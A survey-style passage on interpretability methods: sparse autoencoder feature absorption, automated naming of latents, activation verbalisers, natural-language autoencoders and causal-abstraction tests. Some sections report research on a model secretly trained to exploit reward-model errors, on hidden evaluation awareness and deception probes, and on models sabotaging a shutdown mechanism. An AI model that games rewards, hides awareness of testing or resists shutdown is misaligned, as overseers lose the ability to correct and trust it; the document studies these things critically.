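A penalty on active entries can also leave gaps in a general latent, which researchers call feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose give an example from work by Chanin and colleagues, with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the model writes a separate direction for each concept. Both directions are always present on "lion", so a single "lion" latent that covers both incurs a smaller penalty than two latents would, as with the merged vector for "request" and "please". The "starts with L" latent remains in the dictionary for other words but is no longer active on "lion". A researcher who checks it on "lamp" and "letter" will give it a sensible name and may never notice the exception. A researcher who sees that it is inactive on "lion" could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the word's first letter there.

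Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured a similar effect for words that start with "a". They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The table gives the percentage of words with each beginning that activated the latent for "a":

| Latents in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |

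The SAE with 2,048 latents also had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their dictionary vectors included part of the direction for "a". Much larger SAEs again had a latent for all words starting with "a". The smaller SAEs also kept this general latent when Peng and colleagues let them use as many active entries as the largest ones. This suggests that the SAE with 2,048 latents lost the general latent because it had too few active entries, not because the model lacked the general feature.

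### The case for recoverable features

These results are part of a wider argument by Peng and colleagues that models have basic features and that SAEs can find them. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from one dictionary, that the directions are distinct enough, and that every combination of K features occurs with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations as compactly. Another dictionary cannot use fewer than K active entries, and if it is smaller, some activations require at least 2K.

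The theorem rules out the nine colour-and-shape latents if the strengths vary freely. A single "blue square" vector can rebuild blue and square in only one ratio, so it fails when one is strong and the other weak.

The animal example is different because the training data may contain only whole animals with fixed proportions. In that case, a dictionary with one vector per animal can reconstruct every activation with one active entry. This is the economical dictionary that the theorem identifies, even though the model draws with fifty variables. The theorem is about the most economical description of the activations, and the model may compute with different units. Peng and colleagues also stress that the theorem does not prove that real models satisfy its assumptions.

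Peng and colleagues also show that a dictionary with too few entries should recover the most common features first. Korznikov and colleagues observed this pattern in their synthetic data and regarded it as a failure. On Peng and colleagues' account, it means researchers should train larger SAEs and allow enough active entries.

The theory also predicts that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70 per cent of the dictionary vectors in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs.

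This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results, because a stable core of common features can exist even if most of a large dictionary changes with the seed. Seventy per cent of 4,096 vectors is about 2,900, or just over 2 per cent of a dictionary with 131,072. But the evidence for this core comes from embedding models, and it may not carry over to the activations inside a model that writes text.

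Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on different collections of text, such as one drawn from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. These SAEs shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their dictionary vectors. For principal components, the share was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent, so SAEs depend less on the texts than this older method does. But a large share of the SAE vectors still had no match in the other dictionary, so a researcher's choice of texts still largely determines which features the SAE finds.

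### Scoring against a dictionary of known concepts

Another way to evaluate an SAE is to compare it with a dictionary that a researcher has built from labelled concepts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the GPT-2 task that they had used in their study of patching, where the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They described each sentence by the recipient, the giver and the order of the two names. They then computed a vector for each value by averaging, for example

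u(recipient = Mary) = average activation when Mary receives − average activation over all sentences

and approximated every activation as

h ≈ average + u(recipient) + u(giver) + u(order)

This supervised dictionary let them change one attribute at a time with good control over the model's answer. They used it as a benchmark for SAEs and found that some SAEs trained on sentences from the task were about as good for editing. Their editing tests do not require an SAE to have the same directions as the benchmark, so a different dictionary can do equally well.

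However, the tests require the researcher to decide what a successful edit should change. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes a "crucial modeling decision". They took their attributes from an earlier analysis of the circuit for this task, and the alternatives they tried did no better. This is reasonable evidence for their choice, but few tasks have been studied so thoroughly.

They also observed that SAEs tend to split what seems to be a single concept into many latents. Whether this is a fault depends on how the model works. If GPT-2 represented "Mary, named first" and "Mary, named second" as separate units, an SAE with a latent for each would be right, but a benchmark with one vector for Mary would count this as over-splitting. Similarly, an SAE with a latent for each animal would score perfectly against a dictionary of animals and badly against the fifty variables the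 model uses to draw them.

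## How features and components get their names

Even if a latent matches a unit the model uses, researchers still need to name it. They name neurons and other components in much the same way.

### From top examples to a score

A person or a language model reads the texts on which a unit is most active and describes what they have in common. In a common automated scoring method, a language model then uses this description to predict the unit's activity on other texts, and the description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

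According to Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI first automated the naming of neurons in 2023, working on GPT-2, and other researchers later applied the approach to sparse autoencoders.

Someone who sees only the examples that activate a unit most strongly learns nothing about its weaker responses, or about kinds of text missing from the collection. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that one BERT neuron seemed to represent different concepts when they took the top sentences from different collections. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of English in any single collection.

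The describer also has to answer in human words. It will nearly always give an answer when asked what twenty texts have in common, even if the unit responds to a mixture of things or to a distinction that has no name.

The score then rewards partial overlap. If activity and prediction are both simply yes or no, the correlation is

r = (nb − ap) / √(a(n − a)p(n − p))

where n is the number of tokens, a the number on which the unit is active, p the number on which the name predicts activity, and b the number on which both are true. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and its name fits 50 of these and no others. Then r is 0.71, although the name misses half of what the unit responds to.

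As Šekrst and Geld note, Bills and colleagues acknowledged that the score cannot distinguish what a unit does from something merely correlated with it. Heap and colleagues' results with random networks show that a high score can mean little. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. When they intervened on the neurons, they found little evidence that the neurons played the causal role the descriptions suggested.

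### Two names for the same examples

A latent in Llama 3.1 8B has the machine-written description "references to coffee". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that this latent is also active on the word "coffin". "Coffee" and "words beginning with *coff*" fit the coffee examples equally well, so choosing between them requires another kind of text.

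An ordinary score would hardly distinguish a name that is too narrow from the correct one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens activate the latent, 98 of them in "coffee" and 2 in "coffin". The latent's activity then has a correlation of 0.99 with the name "coffee" and 1 with "words beginning with *coff*". About two-thirds of random samples of twenty active tokens would contain no "coffin" (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). If the latent responds more strongly to "coffee", the top examples might never include "coffin".

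A sentence about a funeral distinguishes the two names, because only the second predicts that the latent will be active. Ronge and colleagues also tested the latent's effect by suppressing it while the model continued the sentence "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the". The model normally wrote about a coffin, but with the latent suppressed it used words such as "casket" instead. Suppressing a latent for coffee should not cause this change. The model kept the idea of a coffin and avoided only the word, which fits a latent for letters.

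They argue that latents like this undermine the claim that sparse autoencoders extract human concepts. But this one comes from layer 29 of 32, close to where the model chooses its next token, so a latent for the beginning of a word is not very surprising there. A latent in layer 18 with a similar description was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, which shared letters cannot explain.

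### When a description fits only some contexts

Ronge and colleagues found several other descriptions that do not match what the latent does:

| Machine-written description | Behaviour of the latent |
|---|---|
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also active on "exposure" in photography, and suppressing it removes the word there |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | Also active on "morsel" and "morals" |
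| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Inactive on "coffee" alone, but active on "cup of poison" |
| Climate change and its impacts | Active on 96.67 per cent of all tokens |
| Monetary values and financial information | Most active on the marker that opens every text |

A mismatch between a label and its latent is not enough to identify the cause. The describer may have chosen a poor phrase for a sensible unit, or the latent may be a mixture that the model never uses as a unit.

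Descriptions may also be too similar to distinguish one latent from another. Five latents in layer 18 have descriptions that mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each description, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for cafés and coffee culture, and concluded that the descriptions do not distinguish the latents. Their figures are slightly more favourable, since the latent with the matching description responded most strongly for two of the five groups of terms. The lead was clear for cafés (4.18 against 2.50 for the runner-up, after rescaling) and narrow for the most general coffee latent (2.02 against 1.81).

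Some descriptions matched the latent's effect on the model's output. Strengthening a latent described as regret, mourning and sadness turned the continuation of "The best thing that ever happened to me was" into a sad story. Other descriptions matched only at certain strengths. Strengthening a tennis latent a little changed the model's continuation of "My favorite sport is" from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only when the strength was doubled. The study used hand-picked examples, so it does not show how often descriptions fail.

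An intervention is more convincing when the feature's name predicts a specific new output. Šekrst and Geld describe earlier work in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature they had named "Texas" became active before the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which few wrong names for the original feature would have predicted.

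### Choosing the names before training

Another approach is to choose the names first and then train a model to use them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Atlas, built for this purpose. Atlas extracts hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merges them into over 33,000 concepts, and trains an annotator that labels any text one chunk at a time.

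They used these labels on more than a trillion tokens to train Steerling-8B, a language model that represents each concept as a direction. Its score for each possible output token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and from an unnamed part. Larger models of this kind predicted the concepts more accurately and depended less on the unnamed part.

Madsen and colleagues also tested with human annotators whether people can interpret the concept library. This test is useful because a machine may produce names that nobody understands, but people can also understand a name that the labeler applied wrongly. If the labeler marked every training text containing "please" as polite, training would give the model a "politeness" direction that tracks that word, and readers would still understand the name.

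### Describing activations in free text

A verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activations in free text, without first dividing them into units. To use one, the researcher replaces one of the token vectors in the verbaliser's prompt with an activation from the target model and adds a question or an instruction. The verbaliser then writes a reply.

The reply may contain information from the activation, but it may also draw on the verbaliser's own knowledge. If the activation reveals that the text was about Japan, the verbaliser can name the yen without further information from the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with an input-only baseline, giving the same language model the original text and the question but no activations. If this baseline does as well as the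 verbaliser, correct answers don't show that the verbaliser has found anything beyond the text.

They tested two methods. Patchscopes needs no training when both models are the same and reads one activation at a time. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions from the activations of all the tokens at one layer. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbaliser, the shares of correct answers were:

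| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. LIT did beat the baseline on Llama for both questions about athletes, perhaps partly because only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted and LIT had learned to answer briefly.

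Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone and again averaged 0.64. So the activations contain enough of the text to account for LIT's results on these questions.

When Ministral read Llama's activations using LIT, it answered between 0 and 20 per cent of the questions in each set correctly, compared with 41 to 84 per cent when Llama read its own. This makes it doubtful that one model can serve as a general translator for another, although Ministral may not have learned to read Llama's vectors well enough.

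To separate the verbaliser's knowledge from the target model's, researchers invented people and trained the target on their biographies. When a person's attributes suited the name, LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3 per cent. The verbaliser's answers then matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With made-up attributes, every method scored zero.

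They next trained the verbaliser on the made-up facts. If it only translated activations, it should not have produced these facts when the target had not been trained on them. Yet LIT averaged 27 per cent over the six attributes with such a target, and 24 per cent with one that had been trained on the facts. Patchscopes averaged 37 and 35 per cent.

None of these scores is high, since guessing among ten or fewer possible answers would give at least 10 per cent. A linear probe on the informed target's activations reached only 18 to 38 per cent, so those activations may have held little readable knowledge for a verbaliser to find. But the verbalisers' answers about the ignorant target must have come from something other than that target's knowledge.

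### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) tests a description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. In the version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a verbaliser turns the activation h into a text z, and a second model, the reconstructor R, turns z back into a vector. Training minimises the average of

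‖h − R(z)‖²

For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

This loss doesn't require readable English, and without initial training the verbaliser wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and trained the verbaliser on the answers, so an NLA starts from one language model's idea of what another might be thinking. The researchers admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser's later descriptions close to the style it learned from Claude's answers.

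Even so, there is good evidence that the descriptions contain information about the target. The NLA's description of the model's activation at the end of a rhyming couplet's first line mentioned a plan to end the second line with "rabbit". Researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

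The descriptions have also led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers.

In another test, automated agents investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Agents with an NLA could identify this training as the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data, while adding a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the same hidden knowledge. This is not a problem for an audit, but it means the result cannot show how much of that knowledge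 was in any particular activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all the tasks they used to track the NLA's progress. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) chose tasks on which a model with the full text does not do well. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author, giving it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways they asked.

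This is the best evidence so far that a verbaliser can add something to the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the clues were there, but Qwen did not report them. Part of the gain may still come from the verbaliser's training, which taught it to describe texts in a way ordinary Qwen had not learned.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested NLAs on vectors built by adding and subtracting the activations of words, as in "king − man + woman". The descriptions mostly named the expected result and rarely the subtracted word. No text had produced these vectors, so the verbaliser could not have produced the descriptions just by recovering an input text.

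### Picking out an activation and describing it correctly

A description scores well on reconstruction if it picks out its activation, and a partly false description can do that. "The tall man in the red hat" may be enough to find someone in a crowd even if his hat is orange. This is Šekrst and Geld's main objection to NLAs.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the objection on one public NLA. The reconstructor turned competing descriptions into vectors, and the description whose vector was closest to the real activation won. The NLA's own description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Against copies in which a language model had changed a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", it won only 60.2 per cent of comparisons. With a standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly better than chance.

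But the test treats the original description as true. NLAs often make false claims, and if the altered claim was false to begin with, there was no reason to expect the original description to do better than the altered one. The result shows that the reconstructor is nearly insensitive to single claims, but not how many claims are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's claims about the input text and found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific source that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Nobody can check claims about the model's own processing in this way, because there is no text to compare them with.

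More training does not reliably make descriptions more informative. After the first hundred training steps in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period, even though reconstruction kept improving. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they used this reward only briefly at the end.

NLAs are also poor at explaining causes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that three interpretability tools, including an NLA, gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone when predicting how an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The NLA's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools did help to uncover what narrow training had taught a model. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain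 of thought?* concludes that open NLAs can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal the steps a model uses to solve a maths problem when it doesn't write them down.

### Psychological names

Naming a feature "deception" or "intention" is a stronger claim than naming one "coffee", and researchers disagree about what evidence would support it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, counted a transcript as showing "evaluation awareness" if any of 50 NLA descriptions from it referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned a test in its answers. Steering towards awareness raised the rate, steering away lowered it, and more realistic prompts never raised it.

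Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formats would respond in the same way. Devbunova's probes responded strongly to format, so this is a serious possibility. Researchers could distinguish the two names by testing the state on a real user's request in exam format, or on an evaluation that looks like ordinary use but that the model could recognise from some other cue.

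Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find similar problems throughout research on deception, scheming and self-preservation. "Intention" has no agreed formal definition, so researchers measure proxies for it. A model that appears to pursue a goal may have one, but it may also be playing a role, following an ambiguous instruction or applying a learned habit of finishing tasks. One study described some models' sabotage of a shutdown mechanism as self-preservation, but a later investigation attributed much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and incentives to complete the task.

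Deception probes may respond to villainous characters, role-play or high-stakes vocabulary. The tests can also be unsound. Gupta and colleagues found that 18 per cent of the prompts in DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios for measuring deception, lacked the facts needed to determine the truth.

They accept psychological names but ask for evidence that fits the claim, with more evidence for a claim about an internal mechanism than for one about behaviour. If "deception" is the right name for a direction, the direction should be active on lies about any subject and inactive on honest discussion of lying. If "villain vocabulary" is a better name, the opposite should happen in many of these cases.

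The best argument for psychological names is that they allow such predictions about new settings, and there is a reason to expect the predictions to succeed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, according to which a language model first learns to simulate many characters from text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If this is right, the terms people use to predict each other should also work, at least roughly, for the assistant.

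The model with the secret training was taught to act on 47 supposed biases of reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. The description "it does what it believes the reward model will score highly" could predict quirks not yet seen, which a list of known quirks would not. Agents with an NLA were better at finding this description, but they did not find significantly more of the individual quirks.

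## Fitting a hypothesised algorithm to a network

A name describes a single latent or neuron, but to explain a whole behaviour, a researcher has to say how several parts work together. One precise way to do this is to write down an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. Causal abstraction tests this by checking whether interventions on the network and corresponding interventions on the algorithm have matching effects. The test requires a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and the result depends heavily on which translations the researcher allows.

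### One swap, step by step

A good language model continues "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, test a simple algorithm for this task, which researchers call indirect object identification. If A is the first name and B the second, the algorithm has two steps:

- Set a variable v to ABAB if A is the giver, or to ABBA if B is the giver.
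- Answer B if v is ABAB, or A if v is ABBA.

The test compares this algorithm with the network:

1. Choose an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns the activation h into an equally long list of new numbers, and reserve some of these numbers for v.
2. Run the network on two prompts, a base and a source. In the base run, replace the numbers reserved for v with those from the source run.
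3. Turn the result back into an activation with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
4. In the algorithm, also give v its value from the source, and check whether the two answers agree.

Suppose the base is the Juana prompt, where v is ABBA, and the source is "Omar and Lena found a key in the park. Omar gave it to", where v is ABAB and the answer is "Lena". With v changed to ABAB, the algorithm outputs name B from the base prompt, which is "Kristi". The network passes only if its answer changes from "Juana" to "Kristi". An answer of "Lena" would fail, because the swap should transfer the pattern and leave the names unchanged.

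Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues count only the two names in the base prompt as possible answers, so guessing would give an IIA of about 50 per cent.

The map matters because a network may not keep v in neurons of its own. Suppose an activation has two numbers,

h₁ = v + r

h₂ = v − r

where v is 1 for ABAB and −1 for ABBA, and r is some other property. If v = −1 and r = 3 in the base, h is (2, −4). If v = 1 and r = 5 in the source, h is (6, −4). Copying h₁ from source to base gives (6, −4), which changes r as well as v. A linear map solves this by computing z₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 = v and z₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2 = r. Swapping z₁ alone gives (1, 3), which φ⁻¹ turns into the activation (4, −2).

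Sutter and colleagues compare three kinds of map. The identity map leaves h as it is, so each variable must have its own neurons. A linear map lets each variable have its own directions. A non-linear map, for which they use a reversible neural network, can find a variable however the activation encodes it. Each layer of a reversible network changes one half of a vector by adding a function of the other half, so subtracting that function undoes the change.

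Researchers usually find the map φ by gradient descent. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust φ until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. The hypothesised algorithm therefore supplies the training labels, as the researcher's concept does for a probe.

### Why every algorithm fits

With no limit on the map, Sutter and colleagues proved, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, with an IIA of 100 per cent. The proof needs five assumptions:

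| Assumption | Meaning | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could number all possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | Texts and digital images, but not inputs made of arbitrary real numbers |
| No lost inputs | Different inputs give different activations at every layer | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding |
| Reachable outputs | At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer, without a tie | Can fail in theory for large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice |
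| Enough room | Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer | Most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
| A correct network | The network gives the right answer to every input | Networks that have learned the task |

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. There are only countably many inputs, but each coordinate of z can take uncountably many values, so the map can give every ordinary activation a different value in each coordinate. For example, if the Juana prompt gets 0.31 in the coordinate for v and 0.58 in the spare one, and the Omar prompt gets 0.72 and 0.94, then either coordinate alone is enough to identify the prompt.

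The swap produces (0.72, 0.58), which no ordinary prompt produces, so φ⁻¹ can map this pair anywhere without affecting ordinary runs. The two codes identify the two prompts, which determine the algorithm's answer, "Kristi". The construction maps the pair to an unused activation from which the rest of the network outputs "Kristi". By the third assumption, at least one activation produces this output. Because the network is continuous, nearby activations produce it too, so there are more than enough for all the swaps.

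Here the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only must be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, since it requires perfect information about both the activations and the rest of the network. The theorem does not show whether training could find such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Perfect scores for networks that cannot do the task

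To test whether training does find such maps, Sutter and colleagues first used a small MLP with three layers of 16 units. It received four vectors and had to classify whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. The trained network was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities and then compares them. With linear maps, its IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the first two. A researcher might conclude from this that the network no longer represents the equalities in the third layer. With non-linear maps, IIA was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex map still gave an IIA of over 80 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights.

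Not every algorithm fitted in practice. One that copies the first vector unchanged scored about 50 per cent with every map. The first vector seems to be recoverable from the activations, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small.

Another experiment provides stronger evidence, because the right algorithm was known. If p, q and r each state that a pair of vectors is equal, two algorithms always give the same answer:

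(p and q) or (q and r)

q and (p or r)

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer and another to use the second, and then tested both algorithms on both networks. The IIA in that layer was approximately:

| Network trained to use | Map | IIA of the first algorithm | IIA of the second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | identity or linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
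| First algorithm | non-linear | nearly 1.00 | nearly 1.00 |
| Second algorithm | identity or linear | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Second algorithm | non-linear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The simpler maps identified the algorithm that each network had learned, but the non-linear map fitted the wrong algorithm about as well as the right one.

For the task with Juana and Kristi, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, intervening at the middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm still fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. It fitted the trained 31M and 70M models less well, even though they had learned a good deal about language. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes information harder for the map to extract.

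The theorem does not cover these models, because they do not solve the task. But their wrong answers in ordinary use constrain the map very little. Swapping a prompt with itself leaves the activation unchanged, so the network's output cannot change either. A swap between two different prompts can produce a new combination, and training can adjust the map until the network outputs the algorithm's answer for that combination.

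The 410M model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including those before this point. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

### Simpler maps and new names

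An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. Linear maps distinguished the two logical formulas, and on Pythia their results tracked the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues see this as some intuitive support for the idea that the model encodes this variable linearly, but say they cannot make the argument formal. The IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

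Restricting the map also assumes part of the answer. A linear map, for example, will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Researchers faced the same choice when deciding how much capacity to give probes, and never agreed on a rule. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma, and recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear features. Without such a reason, a researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

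A better response is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main Pythia experiment, the new test sentences reused names from the training set. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410M model with separate sets of names for training and testing. They could no longer find an alignment for the random model, even with a complex map. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

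One would expect this result if the map for the random model had memorised how particular names appear in the activations, while the trained model encodes the pattern independently of the names. The experiment covers only one layer of one model, but it is more informative than the original IIA because it separates the trained model from the random one without assuming that features are linear.

Testing with new names still cannot determine what v represents. In every ABBA prompt, the right answer is the first name, so the swapped numbers could encode who the giver is, or that the model has already chosen the first name as its answer. A prompt ending with "The person who gave it away was" would distinguish these possibilities, because the giver would then be the answer.

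### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before researchers applied it to neural networks. Suppose a program goes through the states on, off, on. A rock is never in the same physical state twice, because its temperature changes and its atoms move. Someone could call its state at noon "on", its state a second later "off" and the next one "on" again, and under those labels the rock would have gone through the program's states. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments of this kind against the view that a system implements a program whenever its states can be matched to the program's.

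David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation requires more than matching one sequence of events. The match must also hold for states the system could have been in but was not. And if the program's state has several components, each must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and those parts must have the right causal relations to one another. The rock fails these requirements because nobody has shown that it would have followed the program from a different starting state.

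In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument. Every algorithm still fits, even though the swaps test what would have happened under other conditions and each variable has its own coordinates. However, the coordinates are parts of the network only after translation. Insisting on the network's own neurons would rule out the lookup map, but also many explanations that seem right. In earlier work on the equality task, Geiger and other colleagues could not match the algorithm to sets of neurons in a trained network, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal it.

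Geiger and colleagues accept that implementation is easy to achieve. They illustrate this with two circuits for the equality task. Let same(x, y) be 1 if x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. The first circuit computes

b₁ = same(a₁, a₂)

b₂ = same(a₃, a₄)

answer = same(b₁, b₂)

and the second computes

d₁ = same(a₁, a₂)

d₂ = same(same(a₁, a₂), same(a₃, a₄))

answer = d₂

In the second circuit, d₁ has no effect on the answer, and no variable records whether a₃ and a₄ are equal. But same(d₁, d₂) always equals b₂, so an invertible translation turns the second circuit's variables into the first's. To imitate a change to b₁, a researcher must fix d₁ and replace the function that computes d₂.

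On their account, the second circuit implements the first, because the translation gives complete control over it in the first circuit's terms. But it may lack explanatory value, which they judge by whether an algorithm helps predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare those judgements. If she uses the first algorithm, she should also manage the task with arrows once she can tell up from down. A lookup table covering only shapes and faces would not support that prediction.

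Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency. Geiger and colleagues' claim that reversible networks could not learn the maps the theorem requires is less convincing. It is true of the algorithm that copies the first vector, but Sutter and colleagues' reversible networks fitted several other algorithms almost perfectly.

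Their answer is persuasive for a researcher who wants predictions, but it is less helpful for one who wants to know which of two algorithms a network uses when both predict the same behaviour. That researcher might compare the network's intermediate steps with those of each algorithm. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that IIA does not directly check whether these steps agree. They divide the network and the algorithm into matching steps and test each step alone and together with all the steps before it. Testing them together matters because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps fails on 5 per cent of inputs, the whole sequence could fail on up to half of them.

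These tests also need a function that translates activations into the algorithm's symbols. Without restrictions, this function could be a lookup table too, so checking the intermediate steps helps only if the translation is simple or has to work on new inputs.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that several explanations can fit even without complicated maps. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, for example:

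(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The first works out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. The second looks for each input being 1 alone.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed its circuits, kept those that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and looked for logic gates consistent with each neuron's activations. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables with perfect IIA. For this one network, they found:

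| Kind of explanation | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Readings of one such circuit as logic gates | 535.8 on average |
| Readings of all 85 circuits together | 45,543 |
| Algorithms with perfect IIA, out of two tested | 2 |
| Ways to match these two algorithms to neurons with perfect IIA | 159 |

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

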